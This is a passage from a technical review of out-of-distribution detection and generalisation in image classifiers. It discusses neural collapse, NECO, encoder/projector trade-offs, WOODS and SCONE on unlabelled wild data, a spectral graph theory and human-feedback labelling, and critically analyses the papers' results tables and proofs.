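The argument starts from neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It appears when engineers keep training a network after it has stopped making errors on its training images. Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023), in *NECO*, set out its four properties:

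1. Within each class, the features of the training images shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
2. The class means become equally distant from their common centre, and spread out until every pair is the same angle apart. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF). Three class means form a triangle, with angles of 120° at the centre. With a hundred classes, every angle is about 90.6°.
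3. The last layer's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
4. The network's prediction becomes the class with the nearest mean.

Researchers measure the first property with a ratio:

NC1 = trace(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of the features within classes, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means. The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which works like division but leaves out any direction in which the class means don't differ. A lower NC1 means stronger collapse. In the last section's example, body shape averaged +1 for cars and −1 for trucks, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each class. The variance is 0.0625 within classes and 1 between them, so NC1 is 0.0625 / 2, or about 0.03. If further training cut the standard deviation to 0.05, NC1 would fall to about 0.001.

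Whiteness had the same average in both classes, so it doesn't count towards NC1, however much it varies. The means of a hundred classes differ in at most 99 directions, so with 512 features, at least 413 directions don't count towards NC1. A network can therefore have a low NC1 and still keep a lot of detail about its images.

If nearly every car in the training set maps to one point in feature space, a photograph that maps a short distance away is unusual, and most of the space is free for outliers. But collapse makes the features less useful to a new linear layer. To tell hatchbacks from estate cars, the layer needs features that differ between them, and under complete collapse every car has the same features.

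How much collapse on the training images helps detection depends on where images from new classes land, and the collapse does not determine that. In the last section, feature collapse placed the toy car at the centre of the car class, so a tighter cluster there would not help detect it.

### Where new classes land

Ben Ammar and colleagues propose a fifth property to fill this gap. They say that as training continues, the average feature vector of new-class images becomes perpendicular to the mean of every known class. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and saved both at intervals. With CIFAR-100 images and images of house numbers as the new classes, the average deviation from a right angle settled at low values.

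Their detector, NECO, relies on this property. It finds the directions in which the features of known images vary most, and computes

NECO(x) = ‖P h(x)‖ / ‖h(x)‖

where h(x) is the input's feature vector and P h(x) is the part of it that lies in those directions. A car whose feature vector has length 10, with a part of length 9.8 in the main directions, scores 0.98. A deer with a part of length 6 scores 0.6, so the detector treats it as less familiar. Ben Ammar and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on CIFAR and ImageNet benchmarks.

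The fifth property concerns only the average new image, so individual images can still be hard to detect. Suppose the means of cars, trucks and buses lie in a plane, 120° apart, and three images of deer each lie close to a different mean, slightly above the plane. Their positions along the plane cancel out, so their average is at a right angle to all three means, even though each image is close to a known class.

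### An encoder and a projector

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan first trained VGG17, a convolutional network, on a hundred ImageNet classes and tested several of its layers on four sets of new images. More collapsed layers tended to perform better at detection (R = 0.77) and worse at transfer (R = −0.60). Later layers tend to be more collapsed, but they also represent different things from earlier ones, so the correlations cannot separate the effect of collapse from that of depth.

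Their solution assigns the two tasks to different parts of the network. The first part, the encoder, is a standard design without its final layer; with VGG17, it produces 512 features. An extra loss term keeps the feature vectors of different images apart. It scales all the vectors to length one, finds the distance from each image's vector to its nearest neighbour in the training batch, and adds minus the logarithm of that distance. The term has a weight of 0.05 in the total loss. It grows without limit as the distance approaches zero, so no class can shrink to a point.

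This loss estimates the entropy of the features, meaning how widely they spread. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan prove that the entropy falls to minus infinity if the features of each class shrink to a single point, so a loss that rewards entropy discourages complete collapse. Their proof does not link collapse to detection or transfer errors, and they write that this relationship still needs a deeper theory.

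The second part, the projector, has two more layers and turns the 512 features into 512 new ones. Its weights follow the ETF pattern and stay frozen during training, and the network scales the projector's output to length one. In its basic form, an ETF matrix only subtracts the average from its input and rescales the result slightly, so it doesn't bring a class's examples closer together by itself. The clusters have to form as the rest of the network adapts to the frozen weights.

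A trainable final layer then produces the logits for the known classes. The system computes an energy score from these logits to detect inputs from new classes. To learn new classes, engineers discard the projector and train a probe on the encoder's features.

The table compares the two parts with plain networks that have neither the entropy term nor the projector. Both errors are averages over eight other datasets, including flowers, birds and aircraft. The detection error is FPR95.

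| Features | NC1 | Transfer error | Detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, plain | 0.766 | 49.54% | 94.92% |
| VGG17, encoder | 2.175 | 41.85% | 87.62% |
| VGG17, projector | 0.393 | 66.36% | 65.10% |
| ResNet18, plain | 1.110 | 49.42% | 97.40% |
| ResNet18, encoder | 1.762 | 47.72% | 86.17% |
| ResNet18, projector | 0.341 | 63.08% | 69.70% |
| ViT-Tiny, plain | 2.467 | 52.68% | 90.17% |
| ViT-Tiny, encoder | 5.769 | 52.63% | 90.89% |
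| ViT-Tiny, projector | 2.748 | 63.53% | 83.16% |

In all three designs, the encoder transferred better and the projector detected better. The complete VGG17 system, which uses the encoder for transfer and the projector for detection, beat the plain network by 7.69 points on transfer and 29.82 on detection. Error on the known classes rose only from 12.18% to 12.62%. ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, gained 7 points on detection but almost nothing on transfer.

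The detection gains look large partly because the plain networks were so poor at detection. A random score has an FPR95 of 95%, so the plain VGG17 was no better than chance and the plain ResNet18 was slightly worse. The energy score usually does better than this. Its FPR95 was about 52% on Zhang and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet-200 classifier, although that test used different new classes.

Even the best projector accepted about two thirds of the new images. Its FPR95 ranged from 42.35% on flowers to 99.04% on aircraft. One of the hundred known classes is "wing", which may explain why the projector accepted almost every aircraft. Some of the supposedly new images may also show known classes, since one dataset consists of cat and dog breeds and the known classes include more than a dozen dog breeds.

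### Collapse does not predict the results well

In the previous table, more collapsed features do not always have lower detection errors, which suggests that collapse alone does not determine how well features work for detection. The plain VGG17 was much more collapsed than the encoder, with an NC1 of 0.766 against 2.175, but its detection error was 7 points higher. ResNet18 shows the same pattern. The ViT-Tiny projector was slightly less collapsed than the plain network and had a lower detection error.

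Harun, Gallardo and Kanan also changed one component of the VGG17 system at a time. The next table lists the variants from the most collapsed projector to the least.

| VGG17 variant | Projector NC1 | Detection error | Encoder NC1 | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer also a frozen ETF | 0.088 | 69.49% | 3.794 | 57.42% |
| No entropy term | 0.260 | 67.46% | 1.308 | 44.56% |
| Wider projector | 0.320 | 69.73% | 2.341 | 43.33% |
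| Batch normalisation | 0.372 | 69.47% | 1.401 | 51.96% |
| One-layer projector | 0.375 | 87.37% | 1.673 | 45.37% |
| Standard version | 0.393 | 65.10% | 2.175 | 41.85% |
| Entropy weight of 0.1 | 0.428 | 65.87% | 2.861 | 42.62% |
| Squared-error loss | 0.469 | 71.84% | 2.267 | 59.56% |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.00% | 13.953 | 39.38% |
| Projector output not scaled | 0.579 | 68.93% | 1.788 | – |

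Two of the comparisons fit the account well. Freezing the projector strengthened its collapse and cut the detection error from 74.00% to 65.10%, but worsened transfer by 2.5 points. Scaling the projector's output to length one also strengthened collapse and improved detection by nearly 4 points.

Over the whole table, though, the correlation between the projector's NC1 and its detection error is only 0.07. The range of NC1 is wide enough to show an effect, since the highest value is more than six times the lowest, a larger ratio than between the standard encoder and projector. The most collapsed projector had a higher detection error than the standard one. A one-layer projector was about as collapsed as the standard two-layer one, but its detection error was 22 points higher.

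Transfer performance isn't closely related to collapse either. With a squared-error loss, the encoder was about as collapsed as in the standard version, but its transfer error was almost 18 points higher. Freezing the final layer made the encoder less collapsed but made its transfer much worse.

The standard version uses group normalisation, which rescales the features within each image, and a related adjustment to the weights. Batch normalisation, which is more common, uses statistics from a whole batch of images. Replacing it with group normalisation cut the transfer error by 10 points and the detection error by more than 4. The encoder's own features improved at both tasks, with detection error falling from 93.90% to 87.62%. So a design change can improve both transfer and detection in the same set of features.

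These figures include no measure of variation between training runs, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance, but gaps of 10 or 20 points are unlikely to be. The experiments show that the projector's features are better for detecting new classes and the encoder's are better for learning them. The evidence that collapse causes this difference is much weaker.

### Other ways to tighten the clusters

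In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off by changing only the temperature. They divided the logits by a high temperature throughout training, whereas ODIN does this only afterwards. A high temperature makes the predictions almost uniform at first, so the network must make its logits much larger to fit the labels. Much of this growth comes from a few feature directions that line up from layer to layer and dominate the rest. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the logits varied in only 59 independent directions, compared with 99 after ordinary training.

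NECO worked better on this compressed network, with an AUROC of 77.04% on CIFAR-10 images, up from 63.66%, but transfer from the last layer became worse. A probe on the last layer fell short of the best layer's accuracy by 19% after ordinary training and by 50% after training at a high temperature. Earlier layers still held useful detail that the last one had lost, which supports taking features for new tasks from an earlier layer.

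Masarczyk and colleagues call the trade-off fundamental, but their main comparison uses only one detector, NECO, which assumes that known images occupy a few dominant directions. Other detectors might not gain from the compression. The pattern also did not hold for VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, where a high temperature reduced the number of independent directions from 73 to 45 but the transfer shortfall fell slightly, from 58% to 53%.

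None of their networks met all the conditions for strict neural collapse, which would leave 99 independent directions for a hundred classes. The angle between known and new classes also rarely converged to the 90 degrees that Ben Ammar and colleagues describe. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for a trade-off between detection and transfer than for neural collapse as its cause.

Tighter clusters can also make detection worse. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class. The penalty improved ID accuracy but lowered the average AUROC from 94.83% to 93.66%. Ray suggests that it narrowed the gaps between classes and distorted the covariance that the Mahalanobis distance uses. The difference is small, and part of the detector was trained on house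 numbers, one of the three kinds of new image in the test. The result is weak evidence that tighter clusters harm detection, but it counts against a general rule that they improve it.

Researchers even disagree about what a 2023 study by Haas, Yolland and Rabus found. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan cite it as evidence that scaling features to length one strengthens collapse and so improves detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes it as evidence that features close to collapse harm detection, and that scaling partly repairs the damage. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) also treats collapse as harmful, on the grounds that it concentrates the features in so few directions that the network misses unfamiliar images with a simple structure.

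Part of the disagreement may arise because detectors use different aspects of the features. NECO uses only their direction. *BootOOD* (2025) notes that collapse also makes the features of known classes similar in length, so an unusual length could reveal a new class whose features point in a similar direction to those of a known class. Collapse could therefore help one detector and harm another on the same network.

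### What a single feature space can hold

A single feature space can serve both tasks if each task uses only some of the features, so the claim that none can is too strong if taken literally. Suppose we join the encoder's 512 features and the projector's 512 into one vector of 1,024. The final layer can give zero weight to the encoder's features, and a probe for new classes can give zero weight to the projector's. Both then perform exactly as they did before.

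A single layer could also serve both purposes. Ben Ammar and colleagues point out that one part of a feature vector affects the logits and the other doesn't. The first part could collapse into tight clusters while the second keeps details such as those that distinguish a hatchback from an estate car. Ordinary training doesn't reward keeping these details, which may be why the layers that Harun, Gallardo and Kanan tested each did well at only one of the tasks.

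Loose clusters don't rule out good detection either. Janiak and colleagues compared many pretrained vision models and found that the compactness of the classes did not by itself explain how well Mahalanobis detectors worked. The local dimension, which is the number of directions in which similar images differ, also mattered. They argue that good detection requires very compact classes when the local dimension is low, but can work with looser classes when it is high, because a new image can then deviate in many more directions. The product of their measures of compactness and local dimension predicted detection performance across models.

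A classifier can label shifted inputs accurately without the detail that a probe for new classes needs. If cars in snow land on the same point as cars in sunshine, the network labels them correctly and the detector accepts them. The detector can still flag a deer that lands elsewhere. Strong collapse would then help with both classifying shifted inputs and detecting new classes, and the next section describes a graph-based theory in which one representation does both. But if a car in snow lands outside its cluster, a tighter cluster makes it look more unusual, so the detector is more likely to reject it.

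One of the eight test sets, ImageNet-R, may contain cases of this kind. It consists of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and some probably show classes from the hundred the network had learned. The plain VGG17 flagged 4% of the ImageNet-R images, and the projector 39%. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan count every flag as a success, but a flag on a rendition of a known class is a false alarm under the full-spectrum standard.

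## Can unlabelled data from deployment teach a model both?

A classifier in use receives kinds of input that its training data lacked. A car's camera, for example, photographs deer and cars in snow as well as cars in sunshine, and engineers can save these images for further training. The images are easy to collect, but they have no labels to identify the snowy car as a car or the deer as something new.

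Bai and colleagues call such images wild data and describe them as a mixture of three distributions:

P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) × P_in + π_c × P_covariate + π_s × P_semantic

Here π_c is the share of shifted inputs and π_s is the share of new-class inputs. The main experiments use π_c = 0.5 and π_s = 0.1, so a thousand wild images include about 400 ID images, 500 shifted images and 100 images of new classes.

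### Flagging as much as possible

Bai and colleagues' method, SCONE, modifies an earlier method called WOODS. *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues, 2022) introduced WOODS for mixtures that contain only ID and new-class inputs. WOODS trains a network to flag as many wild inputs as it can while flagging at most a small share of the labelled ID images, usually 5%, and keeping its classification loss below a set ceiling. The detector flags any input whose energy is above zero.

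The first limit lets WOODS learn from the mixture without labels. The ID images in the mixture come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so a network that flags few labelled images will also flag few ID images in the mixture. To flag more of the mixture, it has to flag images of new classes. Outlier Exposure has no such limit and treats every image in the mixture as an outlier, although 90% of them were ID in the tests by Katz-Samuels and colleagues. With the same training data, WOODS had an FPR95 7.36 points lower than Outlier Exposure.

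*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) compares detectors on photographs of plant diseases. It describes WOODS's assumption about its data as the most realistic of any method in the study, but the researchers assembled the unlabelled mixture themselves from held-out plant photographs and a separate collection of outliers.

The reasoning behind WOODS fails when the unlabelled data includes shifted images, because neither limit applies to them. In the mixture of a thousand images, a detector that flags all the new-class images and 5% of the ID images flags 120 in total. A detector that also flags every shifted image flags 620, so it scores better on the WOODS objective.

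Bai and colleagues saw this happen with CIFAR-10 as the known data, noisy CIFAR-10 images as the shifted data and house numbers as the new class. WOODS flagged 58% of a validation mixture. New-class images and 5% of the ID images make up only 12% of such a mixture, so most of the flagged images must have been noisy pictures of known classes. WOODS had an OOD accuracy of 52.76%, against 75.05% for an ordinary classifier.

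They argue that WOODS raises the energy of noisy images by lowering all their logits, which makes the predictions more uniform and leads to errors. High energy doesn't require uniform predictions, as we saw with the energy penalty, but the loss of accuracy is clear.

### SCONE's energy margin

SCONE differs from WOODS only in the energy threshold for labelled ID images. WOODS requires nearly all of these images to have an energy below zero, while SCONE requires an energy below a negative margin η, such as −10. Both methods train the model to give wild images an energy above zero. With η = 0, SCONE is identical to WOODS.

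The margin forces down the energy of ID images, which also lowers the energy of shifted images with similar features. If a car in snow has almost the same features as a car in sunshine, a reasonably smooth network can't give one an energy of −16 and the other an energy above zero. Images of deer have less similar features, so the network can still raise their energy.

Bai and colleagues prove a simple version of this for two classes, such as cars and trucks. Let g be the "car" logit minus the "truck" logit, so that a positive g means "car". They set the two logits to g/2 and −g/2, which gives the energy

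E = −log (e^(g/2) + e^(−g/2))

They assume that every labelled image has the right label and an energy below η. Every shifted image must also lie within a distance δ of an ID image of the same class in feature space, and g must change by at most L for each unit of distance. The proposition states that the network labels every shifted image correctly if

η < −log 2 − Lδ/2

The proof takes three steps:

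1. The sum of the two exponentials is at most 2e^(|g|/2). An energy below η therefore requires |g| > −2η − 2 log 2.
2. Labelled cars have the right label, so g is positive for them and exceeds −2η − 2 log 2.
3. A shifted car lies within δ of a labelled car, so its g is lower by at most Lδ. It still exceeds −2η − 2 log 2 − Lδ, which is positive if η meets the condition. The same argument works for trucks with the signs reversed.

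If L is 2 and δ is 1.5, the margin must be below −0.69 − 1.5, or about −2.19. With a margin of −2.5, every labelled car has a g above 3.61. The shift can lower this by at most 3, so g stays above 0.61 and the label remains "car". With a margin of −2, g is only guaranteed to be above 2.61 for a labelled car, so the shift could reverse the label.

### What the proof leaves out

In the proposition, the detector also accepts every shifted image, but this is trivial because it accepts every input in this setting. The two exponentials always add up to at least 2, so no input can have an energy above −log 2 (about −0.69), and the detector flags only energies above zero. It would accept a deer as well as a car in snow. The wild data also have no influence on training, because no change to the network could raise their energies above zero. The result is therefore only about generalisation. The networks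 in the experiments don't have this restriction on their logits and can flag inputs.

Even for generalisation, the guarantee depends on L staying fixed as the margin gets stricter. A network could lower its energy on ID images by doubling all its logits, without changing any predicted labels. L would then double to 4, and the required margin would fall from −2.19 to −3.69.

The assumptions also require features that already separate the classes well. In the example, a labelled car and a labelled truck must differ in g by more than 6, so they must be more than 3 apart in feature space, which is twice δ. Every shifted car is then closer to a labelled car than to any labelled truck, so a nearest-neighbour classifier would classify it correctly without any margin. The proposition doesn't explain how training produces such features. Bai and colleagues support the assumption with a plot in which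 noisy and clean images overlap more after SCONE training than after WOODS training.

### What the margin costs

In the first experiment, the known data were handwritten digits, the shifted data were corrupted digits, and the new class was pictures of clothing. SCONE had an OOD accuracy of 96.51% and an FPR95 of 0.017%, compared with 88.10% and 0.194% for WOODS.

On CIFAR-10, with Gaussian noise and house numbers, the margin improved one ability but worsened the other. The last column gives the share of the unlabelled validation mixture that the detector flagged.

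| Margin η | OOD accuracy | ID accuracy | FPR95 | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (WOODS) | 52.76% | 94.86% | 2.11% | 58.49% |
| −1 | 55.55% | 94.88% | 2.56% | 57.53% |
| −2 | 58.47% | 95.00% | 3.19% | 55.54% |
| −10 | 84.69% | 94.65% | 10.86% | 17.30% |
| −20 | 84.57% | 94.81% | 19.04% | 16.23% |
| −50 | 84.56% | 94.83% | 19.24% | 16.20% |

Lowering the margin from 0 to −10 raises OOD accuracy by 32 points and FPR95 by almost 9. Lowering it further leaves accuracy unchanged and worsens detection. Bai and colleagues tested no values between −2 and −10, where most of the change happens, so a margin of about −5 might offer a better compromise.

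They choose the margin without labels for the wild data, by looking for a sudden drop in the share of it that is flagged. Here that share falls from 55.54% to 17.30%, which suggests the detector has stopped flagging most of the noisy images. The drop would be harder to spot if shifted images made up only a few per cent of the mixture.

Bai and colleagues acknowledge a possible trade-off between the two abilities. Whether SCONE shows one depends on which method it is compared with. SCONE with a margin of −10 beats an ordinary classifier with an energy score on both measures, since that classifier had an OOD accuracy of 75.05% and an FPR95 of 35.59% on the same test. Of the 32 points of accuracy that SCONE gains over WOODS, about 22 recover accuracy that WOODS had lost relative to ordinary training, and about 10 are an improvement on ordinary training.

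SCONE's advantage over ordinary training is less clear on other new classes. It had a lower FPR95 than the energy score on four of five sets, but was slightly worse on cropped photographs of scenes, at 10.23% against 8.26%. On textures its FPR95 was 37.15%, while the Mahalanobis score reached 15.00% on the ordinary classifier without any wild data. However, the Mahalanobis score did badly on some other sets, and an engineer might not know in advance which kind of new input to expect.

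### Does the mixture itself do the harm?

Bai and colleagues also varied the share of noisy images in the mixture, keeping house numbers at 10%.

| Share of shifted images, π_c | WOODS: OOD accuracy | WOODS: FPR95 | SCONE: OOD accuracy | SCONE: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.44% | 1.18% | 76.52% | 1.60% |
| 0.1 | 73.65% | 1.47% | 78.27% | 10.61% |
| 0.2 | 65.55% | 2.19% | 80.70% | 9.97% |
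| 0.5 | 52.76% | 2.11% | 84.69% | 10.86% |
| 0.9 | 52.84% | 1.80% | 86.18% | 13.68% |

In the first row, where the mixture contained no noisy images, WOODS detected almost all the house numbers and was slightly more accurate on noisy images than the ordinary classifier. Learning to flag new classes therefore did not weaken generalisation here. Generalisation got worse when training also taught the model to flag shifted images of known classes, and the harm grew as the mixture contained more of them. SCONE instead became more accurate as noisy images became more common.

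This may explain some of the losses that Zhang and colleagues found with auxiliary outliers. ImageNet contains many photographs of dogs, cars and trucks, which are also CIFAR-10 classes. If their ImageNet-RC outliers included these photographs, they trained the network to give less confident predictions on shifted images of known classes, much as WOODS does. This is probably not the full explanation, because OpenOOD's more carefully chosen outlier set, TIN-597, also lowered accuracy.

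The type of shift also matters. Bai and colleagues repeated the experiment for each of nineteen corruptions, with the corrupted data making up half of the mixture. The table shows the results for six of them and the average over all nineteen.

| Corruption | WOODS: OOD accuracy | SCONE: OOD accuracy | WOODS: FPR95 | SCONE: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 38.22% | 69.32% | 1.63% | 12.80% |
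| Gaussian noise | 52.76% | 84.69% | 2.11% | 10.86% |
| Zoom blur | 69.15% | 90.87% | 0.38% | 7.72% |
| Snow | 88.10% | 90.85% | 2.42% | 13.22% |
| Defocus blur | 94.76% | 94.86% | 0.88% | 11.19% |
| Brightness | 94.86% | 94.93% | 1.24% | 1.41% |
| Average of all nineteen | 81.72% | 90.29% | 1.65% | 7.62% |

WOODS does little harm when the corruption is mild. The network probably can't separate a brightened car from an ordinary one, so the limit on flagging ID images also protects the brightened car. SCONE then has little accuracy to recover, but it can still weaken detection. With defocus blur, it raised accuracy by 0.1 points and worsened FPR95 by 10 points. SCONE's accuracy gain with Gaussian noise, the corruption in the main experiments, was close to its largest, at 32 points compared with an average of under 9.

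A larger test used a hundred ImageNet classes, with Gaussian noise as the shift and photographs of plants as the new classes. OOD accuracy rose from 44.46% with WOODS to 65.34% with SCONE, while FPR95 worsened from 10.50% to 27.13%. Bai and colleagues give no result for an ordinary classifier on this test, so it's unclear whether SCONE improved on ordinary training on both measures.

### Methods built for generalisation

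If outlier training can damage generalisation, training for generalisation might also damage detection. Bai and colleagues tested three generalisation methods without wild data: MixUp, IRM and VREx. IRM looks for features that predict the label equally well in every training environment, and VREx penalises differences in loss between environments. Wang and Li (2024) repeated the comparison in *Bridging OOD Detection and Generalization* and added newer methods, including SharpDRO, a form of robust optimisation. The FPR95 figures below are averages over the five sets of new-class images.

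| Training on CIFAR-10 | OOD accuracy | ID accuracy | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with energy score | 75.05% | 94.84% | 32.87% |
| MixUp | 79.17% | 93.30% | 59.73% |
| IRM | 77.92% | 90.85% | 49.61% |
| VREx | 76.90% | 91.35% | 54.64% |
| SharpDRO | 79.03% | 94.91% | 23.55% |

MixUp, IRM and VREx each gained 2 to 4 points of OOD accuracy but had a worse FPR95 than ordinary training on all five sets. MixUp did especially badly on house numbers, with an AUROC of only 18.78%, which means it usually ranked a house number as more familiar than a CIFAR-10 photograph. (MixUp's published figures for scenes and textures are identical, so one of them may be a copying error.) The test puts IRM and VREx at a disadvantage because they are designed for training data from several environments, and CIFAR-10 is a single collection.

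In Wang and Li's experiments, SharpDRO, a method designed for generalisation, improved both abilities without any outliers or wild data. Compared with ordinary training, it was 4 points more accurate on noisy images and had a lower FPR95 on every set of new classes. These results don't fit their conclusion that generalisation methods can't effectively separate ID data from new classes.

### Training on the conditions of the test

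SCONE's training mixture contains the same kind of noise as the test, and its new-class images come from the same source. For each of the five new-class sets, Bai and colleagues built a separate mixture, trained a network on it, and tested it on other images from the same sources. For example, the network trained on a mixture containing house numbers was tested on other images of house numbers.

This setup fairly represents a camera that keeps working on the same roads, and the method is appealing because such data are freely available. It doesn't show that a network trained on noise and house numbers could also handle fog and deer. The post-hoc detectors never saw the test conditions, so SCONE's advantage over them comes partly from the extra data. A variant called Temp-SCONE addresses deployment data that change over time and belongs with the models that adapt after deployment.

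The new classes in the CIFAR-10 experiments are also easy to detect, because house numbers, textures and scenes look very different from animals and vehicles. SCONE depends on the assumption that shifted images are closer to the known data than new classes are. New classes that resemble the known ones would be a much harder test of that assumption, since a van may well be closer to a car in sunshine than a car in a blizzard is.

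The results on PACS are also less impressive than those on noise. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. SCONE averaged 86.4% OOD accuracy, compared with 85.7% for ordinary training and 86.3% for SagNet, the best of the other generalisation methods. It did much better than ordinary training on cartoons but worse on photographs and sketches. If its mixture included unlabelled images in the test style, as the method's design implies, the extra data barely raised average accuracy. Detection was good, with an average FPR95 of 5.68%.

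### Images as a graph

SCONE assumes that cars in snow lie near cars in sunshine. Wang and Li study when training on wild data produces this arrangement. They treat each image as a point in a graph and link similar images, using two sources of similarity.

The first is augmentation. Two images have a strong link if cropping, blurring or recolouring the same original is likely to produce both. The second is the labels. Two images also have a link if they are likely to come from labelled originals of the same class. The total weight of a link is

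w(x, x′) = a × (augmentation link) + b × (label link)

where a and b set the importance of each source. Wild images have no labels, so they connect to the rest of the graph mainly through augmentation.

Wang and Li put these weights in a matrix and divide each entry by the square root of the product of the two images' total weights. They then take the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every image, and a large eigenvalue means that strongly linked images tend to have similar numbers. After rescaling, each image's k numbers serve as its features.

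The matrix is far too large to decompose for a real dataset, but Wang and Li prove that a network can learn the same features by minimising a contrastive loss. This loss pulls linked images together in feature space and pushes random pairs apart. Pulling together images of the same class should help generalisation, and pushing others apart should help detection.

### Angels, tigers and a panda

They work through an example with five images. The known, labelled images are sketches of an angel and a tiger. The wild images are paintings of an angel and a tiger, which are shifted, and a panda, which is a new class in a third style. Augmentation turns one image into another with a probability that depends on what they share:

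- ρ if they share both class and style
- α if they share only the class
- β if they share only the style
- γ if they share neither

Wang and Li assume that ρ is much larger than α and β, and that γ is much smaller than both. With a = 5, b = 1 and very small terms left out, the matrix has five eigenvectors.

| What the eigenvector separates | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Angels and tigers together from the panda | 1 |
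| The panda from everything else | 1 |
| Angels from tigers, in both styles | 1 − 4β/ρ |
| Sketches from paintings | 1 − 4.5α/ρ |
| Angel sketch and tiger painting from the other two | 1 − 4β/ρ − 4.5α/ρ |

The network keeps three features. The first two rows always qualify, so the third feature separates either the classes or the styles, whichever has the larger eigenvalue. It separates the classes if

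(9/8) × α > β

A linear classifier trained on the two sketches then labels both paintings correctly. If the inequality is reversed, the third feature separates the styles instead, and the classifier fails.

Suppose ρ is 1, α is 0.10 and β is 0.08. The eigenvalue is 0.68 for class and 0.55 for style, so the network keeps class and makes no errors on the paintings. If β rises to 0.12, the eigenvalue for class falls to 0.52, below that for style, so the network keeps style instead. Augmentation should therefore change an image's style more readily than it makes one class look like another.

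For detection, Wang and Li calculate the average squared distance S between the sketches and the panda in feature space. Writing α′ for α/ρ and β′ for β/ρ, the distance when the network keeps class is

S = (7 + 12β′ + 12α′) × [(1 − 2β′)/3 × (1 − β′ − ¾α′)² + 1]

When it keeps style, (2 − 3α′)/8 replaces (1 − 2β′)/3. In the first example, S is about 11.0. With the same features, the squared distance between the angel painting and the angel sketch is about 0.014. A detector based on distance would accept the painting and flag the panda, and a linear classifier would label the painting correctly, so one representation supports both detection and generalisation.

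In the second example, where the classifier fails, S is still about 11.0. Detection is easy in both examples because they assume that γ is close to zero, so the panda has almost no links to the other images before training starts. A harder test would use a new class that augmentation could confuse with a known one, such as leopards when tigers are a known class.

The failure in the second example also comes from keeping only three features. The two known sketches then have identical features, so the classifier can't tell them apart. With a fourth feature, the network would keep both class and style, and a linear classifier fitted as Wang and Li describe would label all four known images correctly, whichever of α and β is larger. The condition therefore comes from a shortage of features, whereas real networks have hundreds.

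Wang and Li also consider a panda painted in the same style as the shifted images. The classifier then makes no errors on the paintings for any positive α and β. The panda's links to the paintings let one feature capture much of the difference in style, which leaves another feature to capture class. By the same reasoning, photographs of deer in snow could help a network learn that a car in snow is still a car. Detection can improve or worsen, depending on α and β.

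Wang and Li's results were also consistent with the prediction about generalisation when half the CIFAR-10 classes were treated as known and half as new. OOD accuracy was 88.18% when the new-class images had the same noise as the shifted ones, and between 80.08% and 86.84% when the new-class images came from the five other collections. Wang and Li report no detection results for this experiment, although noisy images of closely related classes would have been the hardest test.

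### How the graph method performs

In the main experiments, Wang and Li train a network with the contrastive loss on labelled and wild data, fine-tune it on the labelled data, and detect new classes with a nearest-neighbour score. Their wild data is SCONE's mixture of CIFAR-10, noisy images and one of five new-class sets. The table shows the published results for all the methods that train on wild data, averaged over the five sets.

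| Method | OOD accuracy | ID accuracy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier Exposure | 41.31% | 94.07% | 12.20% |
| Energy penalty | 31.08% | 92.29% | 8.75% |
| WOODS | 69.23% | 94.85% | 14.82% |
| SCONE | 84.07% | 94.38% | 19.33% |
| Graph method | 84.06% | 92.81% | 10.99% |

Outlier Exposure and the energy penalty harmed generalisation most, as we would expect from methods that treat the whole mixture as outliers. The graph method matched SCONE's OOD accuracy and lowered average FPR95 by 8.34 points. It also beat WOODS on both measures, which SCONE did not. Its ID accuracy was about 1.6 points lower than SCONE's.

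The results behind this average differ widely between datasets. On textures, the graph method reduced FPR95 from SCONE's 37.15% to 12.05%, but it also reduced OOD accuracy from 85.56% to 81.40%. On photographs of places, it was slightly more accurate than SCONE but had a worse FPR95 (40.97% against 37.56%). With a hundred ImageNet classes, it beat SCONE on both measures (72.58% OOD accuracy and 21.00% FPR95), but WOODS detected new classes better.

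These results don't isolate the effect of the graph, because the method also trained its network from scratch for 1,000 epochs and used a different detector, whereas SCONE fine-tuned an existing network for 100 epochs and used energy. Comparing the method with related contrastive methods is more informative. A version without labels in its contrastive training had an FPR95 of 81.30% on cropped scenes, compared with 1.76% for the full method, and its OOD accuracy was 20 points lower. This fits the theory, in which labels increase the distance to new classes and slightly relax the condition for generalisation, from α > β to (9/8) × α > β.

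Performance depends heavily on the weights a and b. On textures, different settings gave OOD accuracies from 60.60% to 81.92% and FPR95s from 12.05% to 52.16%. Wang and Li chose the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out ID images, and it also had the best detection and almost the best OOD accuracy. Engineers could choose weights this way without labelling any wild data.

Office-Home, a collection of images of everyday objects in four styles, is a harder test because the images shift in style and the new classes come from the same collection as the known ones. The graph method's FPR95 was on average 11.3 points lower than that of ANNA, a leading method for this task, but the graph method was often less accurate on the known classes. When trained on artistic images and then given clip art, it had an OOD accuracy of 54.2%, compared with 61.4% for ANNA.

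### Asking people for a few labels

A method that learns from unlabelled data must infer which unusual images belong to known classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Learning with Human Feedback*, Bai, Du and colleagues (2024) replace some of this inference with human labels for a small part of the data. A person labels each selected image with a known class or "none of these".

They choose the images with a score based on gradients. After training a classifier on ID data, they calculate how training it further on each wild image, with the classifier's prediction as the label, would change the weights. They subtract the average change for ID images and find the direction in which the results vary most. An image scores highly if its change is large along that direction, which suggests that it is unlike the ID data.

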